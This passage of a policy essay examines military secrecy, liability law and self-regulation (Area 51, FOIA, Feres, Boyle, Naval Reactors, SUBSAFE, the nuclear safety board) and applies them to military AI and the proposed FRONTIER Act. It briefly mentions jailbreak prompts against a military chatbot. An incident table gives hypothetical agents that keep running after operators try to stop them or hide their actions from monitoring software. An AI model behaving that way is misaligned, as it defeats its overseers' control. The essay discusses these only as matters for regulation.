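Kasza's suit achieved more. EPA staff inspected the site between December 1994 and March 1995, and the Ninth Circuit acknowledged that they did so "as a result of this lawsuit". Nevada officials with the right clearances could read the inspection report. The Air Force also gave the EPA an inventory of its waste, and the two agencies signed an agreement covering future years.

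The public could not see the EPA's inspection reports on the site. RCRA requires the agency to publish such reports, and Judge Pro found no exception for classified ones, but he gave the EPA time to seek a presidential exemption. On September 29, 1995, President Clinton exempted the site from any hazardous waste rule "that would require the disclosure of classified information" to unauthorized people. The site still had to follow the rules on storing and disposing of waste and allow inspections.

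Kasza called this a "rolling exemption" because any official with the power to classify documents could add to it later. The court upheld it, reasoning that RCRA works better if the president lifts one requirement than if he lifts them all. It did not decide whether the exemption was necessary. The government had argued that the criminal law against revealing secrets already overrode the duty to publish. If so, officials could avoid RCRA's yearly presidential finding just by classifying a report. The Las Vegas Sun's *Toxic data at Area 51 ruled confidential* reports that one of the three judges, A. Wallace Tashima, wrote separately that such secrecy should require a presidential order.

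The workers had forced a federal inspection of a base that the government would barely acknowledge. But they never learned what they had breathed, though that information might have helped their doctors, and no court decided whether the burning had happened. The inspection probably could not have settled that question either, because it came more than a decade after the alleged fires. It did show that a regulator with clearance can inspect even one of the most secret bases in the country.

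The state secrets privilege relies heavily on judges trusting the military's account of what is secret, and *Reynolds* gives some reason to doubt such accounts. The widows of three civilians killed in a 1948 B-29 bomber crash asked for the accident report. The Air Force said the plane carried secret equipment, and the Supreme Court upheld the privilege without reading the report. Decades later, a daughter of one of the men obtained a declassified copy. It revealed little about the secret equipment but showed that the Air Force had not fitted heat shields meant to reduce the risk of engine fires. In 2005 a federal appeals court refused to reopen the case. It held that the Air Force had not defrauded the court, because its claim could be read as covering technical details of the bomber as well as the secret equipment.

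### Asking for the records

FOIA requires federal agencies to release records to anyone who asks, unless one of nine exemptions applies. Glen Milner, who lived in the Puget Sound area of Washington State, asked the Navy for its maps and data showing how far an explosion at one of its ammunition depots might reach. The Navy refused, citing the exemption for records about an agency's "internal personnel rules and practices".

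In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that this exemption covers matters such as hiring and pay, not maps of a depot's blast radius. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, accepted that the Navy might have good reasons for secrecy. She wrote that the Navy could classify the maps or the government could ask Congress for a new exemption.

That December, Congress passed section 130e of title 10, the part of federal law that governs the armed forces. It lets the Defense Secretary withhold unclassified information about weaknesses in military infrastructure, including explosives safety information. The Secretary must first find in writing that the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the reasons for withholding the information. The Navy could probably refuse Milner's request today, but an official would have to weigh his neighbors' safety against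 the risk of sabotage and sign the decision.

In June 2026 the department asked for a much wider exemption, a new section 130f, for controlled unclassified information. This label covers documents that are not classified but that staff must handle with care. At present the label alone does not justify refusing a FOIA request. Officials must also cite an existing exemption, according to an opinion piece in the Star-Telegram.

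The proposed text, *Treatment Under Freedom of Information Act of Certain Department of Defense National Security Information*, sets three conditions for withholding a document:

- The document must properly carry the label.
- Releasing it must "reveal vulnerabilities in Department of Defense national defense operations or programs", and exploiting them must be likely to cause significant disruption or damage.
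- The Secretary must determine in writing that the public interest "does not outweigh the harm to the Department of Defense".

The department would have to give the public its written determinations and reasons on request.

For federal requests, the text requires a vulnerability and a written decision as well as a stamp on the document. Some critics overstate how far it goes. The Star-Telegram piece claims that a stamp would be enough, and Lauren Harper, in *The Classifieds*, a newsletter of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, warns that the military could hide hundreds of millions of unclassified records. Still, the requirements may be weak limits, because the Secretary would be judging his own department's records and "vulnerabilities" is a broad word.

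The proposal fits AI particularly well. A list of prompts that make a military chatbot ignore its instructions is clearly a vulnerability an enemy could exploit. A contaminated well is not obviously one, though a map of the water system might be. Keeping the list private until someone fixes the chatbot would be sensible, and security researchers often do the same with software flaws. But the proposal has no such time limit, so the department could also withhold the list after the fix, when it would mainly show how long the flaw had existed.

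State and local governments would face a stricter rule. They could not release information from the department once the Secretary had designated it as covered, even if he had not yet weighed the public interest. A state that received a records request would have to notify the Secretary and give him a chance to make a determination, but the text sets him no deadline. The Star-Telegram's description is roughly right for these records. Section 130e also overrides state disclosure laws, but only after a written determination.

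This could matter a great deal to people near bases, who have often learned of hazards from local officials. San Francisco's health department told residents about the plutonium reading at Hunters Point, and Hawaii's health department published the Navy's investigation of Red Hill. If the Navy had designated those documents under section 130f, the city and the state would have had to withhold them or argue that the designation was improper.

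At the end of July, section 130f was still only a request to Congress. The Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027 had left committee on June 15 (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026), ten days before the department made its proposal, so supporters would have had to add it on the Senate floor, through the House bill or in the final negotiations. A coalition of transparency groups, including the privacy organization EPIC, wrote to four committees to oppose it (EPIC, 2026). It is unclear whether either chamber has since adopted it. In 2017, the department requested a narrower exemption for unclassified information on military tactics and rules of engagement, according to *FAS: Pentagon Asks Congress to Exempt Sensitive Military Data from FOIA* (Nicholas, 2017). Congress left that proposal out of the defense act.

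Even under the current law, FOIA requests are more useful for finding out afterwards who knew what about a danger than for learning of it in time. The department took more than 260 days on average to answer complex requests last year and granted fewer than 17 percent of all requests in full, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Some partial releases are reasonable, since many records contain private details such as names. But the delays are too long for an emergency like Red Hill, where fuel reached the taps within about nine days of the second spill. People also have to suspect that a report exists before they can request it.

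### Compensation for troops and their families

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the government for injuries caused by its employees' negligence. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court excluded injuries to troops that "arise out of or are in the course of activity incident to service". The decision covered three cases. One soldier had died in a barracks fire, another had died after treatment by Army surgeons, and a third had survived an operation in which an Army surgeon left a towel in his abdomen.

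The Court barred these lawsuits partly because troops already receive disability and death benefits without proving negligence. Later decisions added that lawsuits would damage discipline by letting soldiers challenge their commanders in court. This makes sense for an order given under fire, but much less for a surgeon leaving a towel inside a patient. In 2019 Congress let troops file malpractice claims with the department over care in military hospitals, but they still cannot sue.

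*Feres* also makes safety failures harder to discover. In an ordinary lawsuit, the plaintiff's lawyers can demand internal documents and question officials under oath. A soldier whose case never reaches that stage has to rely on the military's own investigation, and the military can withhold the conclusions of its safety investigations as privileged.

Civilians can have more success in court. After the fuel spill at Red Hill, the government admitted negligence, and in May 2025 a federal judge awarded 17 people in a test case a total of about $680,000. The awards were modest, but the case also put the Navy's handling of the spill before a judge.

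Since *Feres* blocks claims against the government, injured troops often sue contractors instead. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the military burned plastics, batteries, medical waste and other rubbish in huge open pits. Troops and others who blamed the smoke for their illnesses brought dozens of lawsuits against KBR, a company that ran some of the pits. A federal appeals court ended the litigation in 2018. It found that the military had decided to use the pits and had controlled how KBR ran them, so a judge could not rule on the claims without second-guessing military decisions. In 2022 Congress passed the PACT Act, which made it easier for veterans exposed to the smoke to get health care and disability pay but didn't let them sue.

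The same act included the Camp Lejeune Justice Act, for people who had drunk the contaminated water. Courts had rejected earlier suits, some because of *Feres* and others because North Carolina law barred claims brought more than ten years after the contamination. The new law removed both obstacles. Anyone exposed for at least 30 days between August 1953 and the end of 1987 could file a claim, and had to show only that the water was at least as likely as not to have caused the illness.

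By 2025 people had filed about 408,000 claims with the Navy and more than 3,000 lawsuits. To resolve claims faster, the government offered fixed payments of $100,000 to $550,000 for certain diseases, depending on the illness, the length of exposure and whether the person had died.

Congress acted 37 years after the base closed the last of its contaminated wells, and many of the people affected had died by then. It also set a filing deadline of August 2024, so someone whose cancer appeared the following year was generally too late. The law covers only one base, so people at other bases with polluted water, including most of those with PFAS, would need Congress to act again or have to sue under the ordinary rules.

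### Would the contractor defense protect an AI developer?

The policy paper *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) warns of a "liability gap" in military AI, where legal protections meant for traditional weapons can shield AI companies when their models fail, "even for risks they should have anticipated and addressed". The paper names no author, though it reads like a proposal from a congressional office.

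It probably refers to the government contractor defense, which the Supreme Court created in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot survived a crash off Virginia but drowned in the cockpit. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that water pressure had held the escape hatch shut because it opened outward. The military's contract required that design. The Court worried that if juries could hold companies liable for following the military's designs, the companies would refuse such work or charge more for it.

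Under *Boyle*, a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product matched them, and the contractor warned the government about dangers known to the contractor but not to the government.

A developer that sells the military the same model it sells to everyone else would probably fail the first condition. The department does not specify how a company trains a chatbot, and no official approves the model's individual weights. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026), the Supreme Court restated that the defense generally does not cover stock products or defects that the government's specifications did not address. It repeated *Boyle*'s example of an air conditioner contract that sets only the cooling capacity. The manufacturer can meet that requirement and also include a safety feature that state law requires, so the contract does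 not excuse leaving it out.

Suppose a chatbot on GenAI.mil gives a mechanic a made-up step in a maintenance procedure, and the mechanic dies following it. If the contract required only an assistant that could answer questions about manuals, the developer would have a weak *Boyle* defense. The mechanic's family would still have to prove the developer was negligent, and the developer could blame the supervisor who let staff rely on a chatbot for repairs.

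Custom models are a harder case. If the department orders a developer to remove a particular safeguard and someone dies because it is missing, *Boyle* would probably protect the developer for following the government's direction, as long as it had warned of the danger. Contracts may increasingly contain such orders. A draft clause for civilian agencies would forbid AI systems to refuse requests on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies", according to Lawfare. A developer with such a clause in a military contract could argue that it was not free to make its model refuse. A general promise to allow all lawful uses would support that argument less, because it covers what the customer may do rather than how the model must work.

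The framework is right that *Boyle* can excuse carelessness. The third condition requires a contractor to disclose only the dangers it knew about, so a company that never ran an obvious test has nothing to disclose. But the company must also meet the first two conditions to use the defense, and with an ordinary commercial model it usually wouldn't.

*Hencely* also narrowed a separate protection for contractors in war zones. In 2016 a Taliban operative working for a subcontractor of Fluor built a bomb at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, partly with tools he had checked out there. He killed five people and badly injured Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise the bomber as its contract required. A lower court still blocked Hencely's suit. It applied a rule from the burn pit litigation that protected contractors working under military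 command in wartime, even if they had disobeyed instructions.

The Supreme Court rejected that rule 6–3. A contractor now has this protection only when its conduct was in effect the military's own decision. The ruling might not have saved the burn pit cases, since the military had chosen to use the pits. It could help someone injured because an AI company broke its contract, for example by installing an untested update to a targeting system.

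Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that lawsuits like Hencely's would interfere with the government's ability to wage war, partly by forcing it to produce sensitive documents and witnesses. This is a serious concern, and contractors are also likely to pass some of the cost of these lawsuits on to the government. Defense companies were expected to rethink their prices and risks after the ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026). Congress could also reverse the decision. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that Congress has already barred suits against contractors over atomic weapons tests.

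For now, an injured person's options depend heavily on who they are and where the injury happened:

| Person injured by a military AI system | Claim against the government | Claim against the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Service member on duty | *Feres* bars it | Possible, unless *Boyle* or state secrets block it |
| Civilian employee of the department | Workers' compensation only | Possible, unless *Boyle* or state secrets block it |
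| Relative or neighbor in the United States | Possible for negligence, but not for most policy decisions | Possible, unless *Boyle* or state secrets block it |
| Civilian in a foreign war zone | The Tort Claims Act excludes it | Possible only if the harm did not come from the military's own decision |

State secrets may be a bigger obstacle than *Boyle*. In 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the Navy frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Families sued the companies behind the Phalanx, an automated gun designed to shoot down incoming missiles, alleging that it was defective. Two federal appeals courts dismissed their cases because trying them would have revealed how the ship's defenses worked. A lawsuit over a targeting model on a classified network would probably face the same problem, since the model's inputs, its test results and the officer's instructions might all be secret.

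The framework would require defense contractors to tell the government about known risks, the limits of their testing, and serious incidents. Companies that knowingly hide serious risks, recklessly ignore warning signs, or misrepresent their systems' safety could face civil liability and penalties. A company that was merely careless would apparently not be liable, and the paper does not explain who could sue or how a court would handle classified evidence. The duty to report might do more good than the liability, because it would not depend on an injured person first finding out that an AI system was involved.

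## When has self-regulation inside the military worked?

When regulators, courts and records requests cannot reach a military hazard, people nearby depend on the military to regulate itself. Two Navy programs have done this very well for decades. Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the reactors that power Navy ships, has never had a reactor accident. No submarine certified under SUBSAFE, the program that protects submarines against flooding, has been lost at sea. The US nuclear weapons plants also regulated themselves, with much worse results.

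### Naval Reactors

A company needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to run a nuclear power plant, but the Atomic Energy Act exempts the Navy's reactors. The commission reviews new naval designs only as an adviser and cannot shut down a ship's reactor. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, usually called Naval Reactors, writes and enforces the safety rules. At the end of 2025 the Navy had 69 nuclear submarines and 12 nuclear aircraft carriers, according to Naval Reactors' *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (2026).

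Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the program for more than 30 years. When he left in 1982, President Reagan issued Executive Order 12344 to preserve his system. The order (Reagan Library, 1982) makes one director responsible for naval reactors from design to disposal. The director also sets and enforces the radiation standards that protect workers, crews and the public, and helps select and train the people who run the reactors.

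The director of Naval Reactors serves for eight years, so will probably still be there to answer for a shortcut when it causes trouble. Most senior officers change jobs every two or three years and have often moved on by then.

The director also heads a matching office in the Energy Department and has direct access to the secretaries of both departments. Both secretaries must agree to end the director's term early, so a Navy secretary who wanted to skip a safety check to get a carrier to sea could not alone replace a director who refused. Congress has also put the order into law, so a president cannot revoke it alone. The latest version, the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), keeps it in force "until changed by law".

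The naval nuclear program also gives junior staff authority by requiring technicians who monitor radiation to stop anyone whose work could lead to a lapse (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026, *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities*). The program counts anything someone could have done better as a deficiency, and managers look at every one. Each shipyard also has an Energy Department representative who reports to the program's director, not to the shipyard's commander.

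In 1967, the Navy's nuclear propulsion program began limiting each worker's radiation dose to 5 rem a year, 27 years before that became the federal limit. Nobody has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979. The total dose across the program in 2025 was about 2 percent of its 1966 peak, although the Navy now has more nuclear ships.

These figures come from the program itself, but outsiders have checked some of them. In 1983 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health found that Portsmouth Naval Shipyard's dose records were complete and accurate. In 1991 GAO reached a similar conclusion about the program's laboratories after a 14-month review. Both reviews are now more than 30 years old.

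The program also decides which injury claims to count. Since 2023 it has left new veterans' claims out of its main table because it considers the Department of Veterans Affairs' awards unscientific. In 2025 veterans filed 1,640 claims and won 128, compared with 73 awards in the table's whole history. The program may well be right about the science, since 89 percent of the lifetime doses were below 1 rem, a fifth of the legal limit for one year. But an organization accused of causing injuries should not be the one to leave those claims out, though to its credit the program gives the missing numbers in a footnote.

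Naval Reactors shows that a program can keep its technology secret while disclosing its effects on people. Its reactor designs are classified, but it publishes yearly reports on workers' radiation doses, radioactivity in harbors and ordinary workplace safety. Japan's foreign ministry posts the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's results for Japanese ports, in *U.S. Navy Report of Environmental Monitoring in Sasebo, Yokosuka, and Nakagusuku Wan* (2026).

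### SUBSAFE

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. The exact cause remains unknown, but Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best account in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. A joint in a seawater pipe probably failed and flooded the engine room. Spray then short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably blocked the air pipes.

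The Navy had been warned about the joints. About 3,000 of them on *Thresher* were exposed to full water pressure. During the submarine's last shipyard visit, workers tested 145 with ultrasound, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship. Fourteen percent were substandard, which suggested that more than 400 of the 3,000 were bad.

The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months after the sinking. The program covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine or let it surface in an emergency. To certify a submarine, the Navy checks the design, materials, construction and testing of those parts. Workers must sign a record of each job, and the Navy keeps the records for the life of the submarine. If a record is missing, the Navy will not certify the work, even if it was done well. Anyone who later opens a certified system must document the repair in the same way.

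Three separate offices share control. Program managers are responsible for cost and schedule, an engineering office sets the technical requirements, and a safety office audits the work. A manager who is running late cannot waive a requirement, because only the engineers can. Before a submarine goes to sea, the official who certifies it must resolve any dissent and confirm that the offices agree.

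Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. It has lost one at sea since. That comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because many of the early submarines were primitive. From the end of the Second World War until 1963 the Navy lost only three, including *Thresher*, or about one every six years. At that rate it would have lost about ten since then, so the improvement is still large, though better submarine design probably explains some of it.

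The one loss was USS *Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. SUBSAFE had not certified it, because the Navy had postponed much of the required work to shorten the submarine's time in the shipyard. Sullivan testified that the evidence pointed to causes that SUBSAFE would not have addressed. But NAVSEA, the Navy command that runs the program, says the cause is unknown. If so, certification might have made a difference.

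SUBSAFE has had serious lapses. In the mid-1980s, audits and equipment failures led the Navy to order a review, which found that after years of success staff had grown complacent and begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The independent safety office, which the Navy had set up in 1985, helped to expose the problem. The program also relies on signed records, which makes it vulnerable to people who falsify them, and it was much slower to catch this kind of fraud. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified test results for steel used in submarine hulls.

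Its narrow scope also leaves gaps. Fire safety, for example, belongs to a different program, and in 2012 a shipyard worker started a fire that damaged USS *Miami* so badly that the Navy scrapped the submarine.

### The nuclear weapons plants

The Energy Department, not the Defense Department, owns the plants that make US nuclear weapons, and contractors run them. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the plants do not need licenses from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026) notes that the law describes the energy secretary as "operator and regulator" of these sites. The secretary must therefore meet the military's demand for weapons and also decide whether the work is safe enough to continue.

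The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made plutonium cores for nuclear weapons from the 1950s until 1989. It had major plutonium fires in 1957 and 1969. After the second fire, independent scientists tested soil outside the plant and found plutonium, much of which had come from leaking waste drums rather than the fires. For years the Energy Department argued that the hazardous waste law did not apply to its nuclear weapons plants, until a federal court ruled against it in 1984 in a case about a plant in Tennessee.

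In June 1989 the FBI and the EPA raided Rocky Flats, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons plant in Colorado. Rockwell, the contractor, pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. The Justice Department will not sue another federal agency, but it could prosecute the company. The Energy Department's own inspectors should have caught the violations, but it took a criminal investigation to do so.

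By then Congress had created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) through a 1988 law. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), Congress was responding to accidents at civilian reactors and to fears that the department had put production ahead of safety. The law excludes Naval Reactors, which already had its own system.

The board is meant to have five members, all nuclear safety experts. It has about 110 staff, including resident inspectors at five sites. Staff with clearances can see classified work. The board can investigate accidents and recommend changes, but it cannot write rules, impose fines or shut down a plant. It must publish its recommendations for comment, and the energy secretary may reject them but must respond in writing.

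The board's staff have found problems that a plant's own managers had missed or accepted. They found that Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico had not analyzed some accidents that could happen while moving radioactive material, such as a truck going off a cliff. The designers of a planned plutonium plant in South Carolina had assumed that workers would notice a spill or fire and leave before receiving any radiation. The board questioned that assumption and asked for a report.

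An advisory committee set up by the department went further in 1995, concluding that outside agencies should regulate nearly every aspect of safety at the department's nuclear sites. OSHA would cover workers, the EPA would continue to cover the environment, and either the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or a stronger version of the board would cover the nuclear facilities. The department agreed in principle and tried outside regulation at a few sites, but dropped it in 1999. Cost was one objection. The board also opposed outside regulation of weapons plants, arguing that its advice was working and that licensing old plants would be expensive.

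### The safety board loses access

The board's advice depends on what the department lets it see. In 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which let officials withhold draft documents. The order also defined public safety as the safety of people outside a site's boundary, which left out the plants' own workers. Congress responded in the fiscal 2020 defense act by limiting the secretary's power to refuse access to the board's staff, and the department then replaced the order.

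The dispute has returned, and the board is now much weaker. It has lacked the three members it needs for a quorum since January 2025. Its only member since October 2025 has been Patricia Lee, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). After a year without a quorum, the board can no longer issue formal recommendations or hold hearings. Its staff can still inspect and give advice, but the secretary does not have to answer that advice as he would a formal recommendation.

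In July 2025 Summers (2025), then the board's acting chairman, told Congress that the department had refused nothing in the previous six months. A year later DNFSB (2026) reported eight explicit refusals in six months and called its problems with access "the most significant in its history". For example, its staff wanted to review electrical testers at the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and take apart nuclear weapons and a stray current could be dangerous. Officials met with the staff twice, then paused the review to consider whether the board had jurisdiction.

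In a March 2026 memo, the department told field offices not to share draft safety rules and to send headquarters any request that might exceed the board's authority. The board attached the memo to a letter of protest to Energy Secretary Chris Wright (DNFSB, 2026). Parts of the memo are reasonable, since the board only advises and has no legal authority over non-nuclear buildings or the safety of the weapons themselves.

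The department's case is weaker on access to information. The law requires the secretary to provide whatever the board "considers necessary", unless the person asking lacks a clearance or a need to know. The law also gives the board access to information about weapons when the board needs it to oversee the plants. In 2020 Congress barred the board from publishing confidential deliberations, which makes sense only if the board can see them. The papers the department has not provided include a memo on removing the requirement to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. That requirement is the central rule of Naval Reactors' radiation program.

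The public has lost information too. In July 2026 the board stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports while it and the department reviewed how to handle sensitive material, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. The dispute was still affecting the Nevada nuclear site in November, according to Neugeboren (2026), *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's nuclear site*. As the department increases production and rewrites its safety rules, it is now harder for anyone outside the department to tell whether the plants have become more dangerous, though none of this proves that they have.

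### Britain's regulator inside the ministry

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after refueling in flight. All 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot air pipe, a danger that had been in the design for decades.

The Defence Ministry and its contractors had recently finished a safety case for the Nimrod, a document meant to identify the aircraft's hazards and show that they were under control. In the *Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The manufacturer had left more than 40 percent of the hazards open, and the people involved had assumed the aircraft must be safe because of its long service record. Haddon-Cave also blamed years of cost-cutting. The official responsible for the Nimrod's airworthiness had to keep the fleet flying and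 save money as well.

In 2010 Britain created the Military Aviation Authority, inside the Ministry of Defence but separate from the people who fly and buy aircraft. Haddon-Cave had not proposed handing military aircraft to the civilian aviation regulator. In 2015 the authority became part of a new Defence Safety Authority, which also covers ships, land vehicles, explosives and military nuclear work. The Defence Safety Authority writes rules, inspects units, investigates serious accidents and can stop dangerous activities. Its head answers to the defence secretary rather than to the service chiefs.

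The authority is still part of the ministry, which funds it and appoints its head. Britain's civilian workplace regulator can formally censure the ministry but cannot prosecute it. It is also hard to measure how many lives the change has saved, because fatal accidents are rare and British forces ended combat operations in Afghanistan in 2014. But the design fixes a fault that Haddon-Cave found, without requiring Britain to show military secrets to a civilian agency.

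### What the successful programs have in common

| Program | Who can stop unsafe work | Does that person also answer for production or schedule? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Reactors | The director, and technicians on the job | Partly | No reactor accident |
| SUBSAFE | Engineers and the safety office, by refusing to agree to certification | No | No certified submarine lost at sea |
| Nuclear weapons plants | The energy secretary and the department's managers | Yes | Plutonium contamination and crimes at Rocky Flats |
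| Nimrod before 2006 | The official managing the fleet | Yes | 14 deaths from a hazard the safety case missed |
| Defence Safety Authority | The authority's regulators | No | Too few accidents to judge |

In both Navy programs, someone with technical knowledge can refuse to let work go ahead, and whoever wants to proceed must prove it is safe. The safety board has technical knowledge but cannot stop work from going ahead. Before the Nimrod crash, the fleet's manager had the power to refuse but also had strong reasons not to use it.

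Complete separation from operations seems less important. Naval Reactors both develops the reactors and regulates them, which is close to the arrangement that failed at the weapons plants. It may have done better because its director does not command the ships, serves for eight years and answers to two departments. A new program that combined the two roles without these unusual protections would probably do badly.

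### Other explanations for the Navy's success

The Navy may have had an easier job than the weapons plants, but other armed services have failed at the same task. The Navy's reactors are all of one basic type, while weapons plants handle many different materials and processes, and a narrow task makes it easier to write exact rules and train people to follow them. The Soviet navy also put pressurized-water reactors in submarines, and accidents with them killed crew members on K-19 in 1961 and workers refueling K-431 in 1985. The US Army also had a small reactor program, and an explosion at its SL-1 reactor in Idaho killed three operators in 1961.

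Money helps, since the Navy can afford inspectors, spare parts and long training courses. A poorer organization would struggle to copy them all. But the government also spent lavishly on nuclear weapons, including during the 1980s buildup, when Rocky Flats was breaking the law, and it gave no one outside the production line the power to stop the work.

The most persuasive rival explanation is that the Navy's mistakes quickly hurt its own submariners. Submarine designers and senior managers often go along on sea trials, so they share the risk. A reactor accident could also close foreign ports to the whole fleet. Neighbors of a leaking waste site, by contrast, may not fall ill for decades, and by then the officials responsible have usually retired.

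Immediate danger to the crew is not enough to make self-regulation work, however. The crews of the Nimrod and the Osprey faced it too, and their services still left known or discoverable hazards in place. *Thresher* is an even closer comparison, because its reactor and seawater pipes threatened the same crew. Rickover's program controlled the reactor, while the shipyard tested the pipe joints only as far as the schedule allowed.

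The Navy reduced shipyard workers' radiation doses far below the legal limit, even though workers cannot feel a small dose and any resulting cancer would appear years later. This also suggests that fear of sudden disaster was not the only reason self-regulation worked. The reductions were possible partly because radiation is easy to measure with a badge, whereas bad judgment in an AI model is much harder to measure.

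## What do AI safety laws already exempt?

AI safety laws already leave out much military use, but some leave out far more than others. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that serve only military purposes. US laws on frontier AI models regulate the companies that train them, so many of a company's duties still apply when the Pentagon is the customer. Neither approach clearly lets anyone outside the Defense Department order it to stop using a dangerous model.

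### What the FRONTIER Act leaves out

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in the U.S. House of Representatives. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), it grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write detailed rules and receive developers' reports.

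Obernolte introduced the bill on July 23, and it was referred to two House committees the same day. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed that referral as the latest action in early September. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that one member had pressed for a committee vote in September and for new wording on containing AI models. By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

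The bill never mentions the military, but it excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. Many of its provisions depend on that definition. A developer's safety framework has to cover catastrophic risks, outside assessors check whether the developer has reduced them enough, and the Commerce Secretary can suspend a model that poses an imminent one. A danger that comes only from the government's lawful use of a model is exempt from all of these provisions.

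There is a good reason for some exclusion of this kind. The bill treats a model that could substantially help someone with a cyber weapon as a catastrophic risk. Without the exclusion, a company that built a model to help the National Security Agency write cyber weapons would have to show how it stops the model from giving that help.

The exclusion probably matters less for a system like Maven, because an officer approves each strike it proposes. A killing falls within the definition mainly when the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention". Lawyers could still argue over whether approval given in a few seconds counts as meaningful oversight. The exclusion would matter most for weapons that select targets on their own and for offensive cyber operations.

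The word "lawful" is hard to apply. A strike that broke the laws of war would not qualify, but the bill does not specify who decides whether a strike broke them. A developer would have to make its own judgment within days, while the military's legal review might take months and remain classified. Developers would probably accept the government's word.

The exclusion affects only some of the incidents that developers must report:

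| Incident | Does the federal-activity exclusion affect it? | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies model weights without authorization | No | A spy copies a model from a military server |
| Loss of control of a model | No | An agent on a military network keeps working after its operators try to stop it |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Yes | A lawful strike by an autonomous weapon kills more than 50 people |
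| A model deceives its developer to get around controls | Partly, because the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk | A military model hides its actions from the developer's monitoring software |

The first two categories matter most to civilians, since a stolen military model could be nearly identical to the commercial one. The FRONTIER Act is also stricter here than California's law, which would require a company to tell the state about the spy only if the theft led to an injury.

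### Who hears about an incident, and when

A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident to the Under Secretary, starting when it learns enough for "a reasonable belief" that the incident has occurred. A company that noticed unexplained copying of a model's weights would therefore probably have to report it before ruling out every harmless cause. When fuel went missing at Red Hill, the Navy did not report it at that stage.

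If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction. On a military base, that agency could be the service's own criminal investigators. It is unclear whether the developer would also have to tell the Under Secretary, because the 72-hour rule applies "except as provided" in the 24-hour rule. Civilian regulators might therefore never be told about the most urgent military incidents.

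Incident reports would be confidential, and only officials with a specific need could read them. State attorneys general could also sign up to receive them. The bill allows classified annexes in notices to Congress but does not set up a channel for classified incident reports. A company could hardly put details of a secret intelligence system in the ordinary form, and the bill does not specify whether the company should send a partial report or none.

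A bigger weakness is that the reporting duty falls on developers, who may not know what happens on a classified network, including what officers ask and what answers they get. The bill does not require the customer to tell the developer about a failure. If an agent went out of control on such a network and nobody told the company, the 72-hour reporting period would never begin, and the incident would go unreported as if the law exempted it.

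Members of the public can also submit incident reports, so in theory a sergeant or a contractor's technician could fill the gap. But the Under Secretary must review only developers' reports and "may" review the public's. Staff who reported incidents would also have little protection. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the June draft protected whistleblowers throughout the industry, but the FRONTIER Act dropped the whole section. Anyone who put classified details in a report to officials without clearances could be prosecuted.

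### Redactions and deferral

The FRONTIER Act handles secrecy better than visibility. A developer may remove information from a published report to protect national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, keep the original for at least five years, and send the Under Secretary a complete copy. California also allows national-security redactions and requires developers to keep the missing text, but it does not require them to send it to the state, so a redaction can keep information from the regulator as well as the public.

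The bill also lets officials challenge some redactions. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a licensed outside organization to assess them at least every six months. The developers would publish the results with redactions. If the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction was too broad, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to examine it and could read the original. The Area 51 workers had no such reviewer within the EPA and had to ask a court to question the Air Force's judgment.

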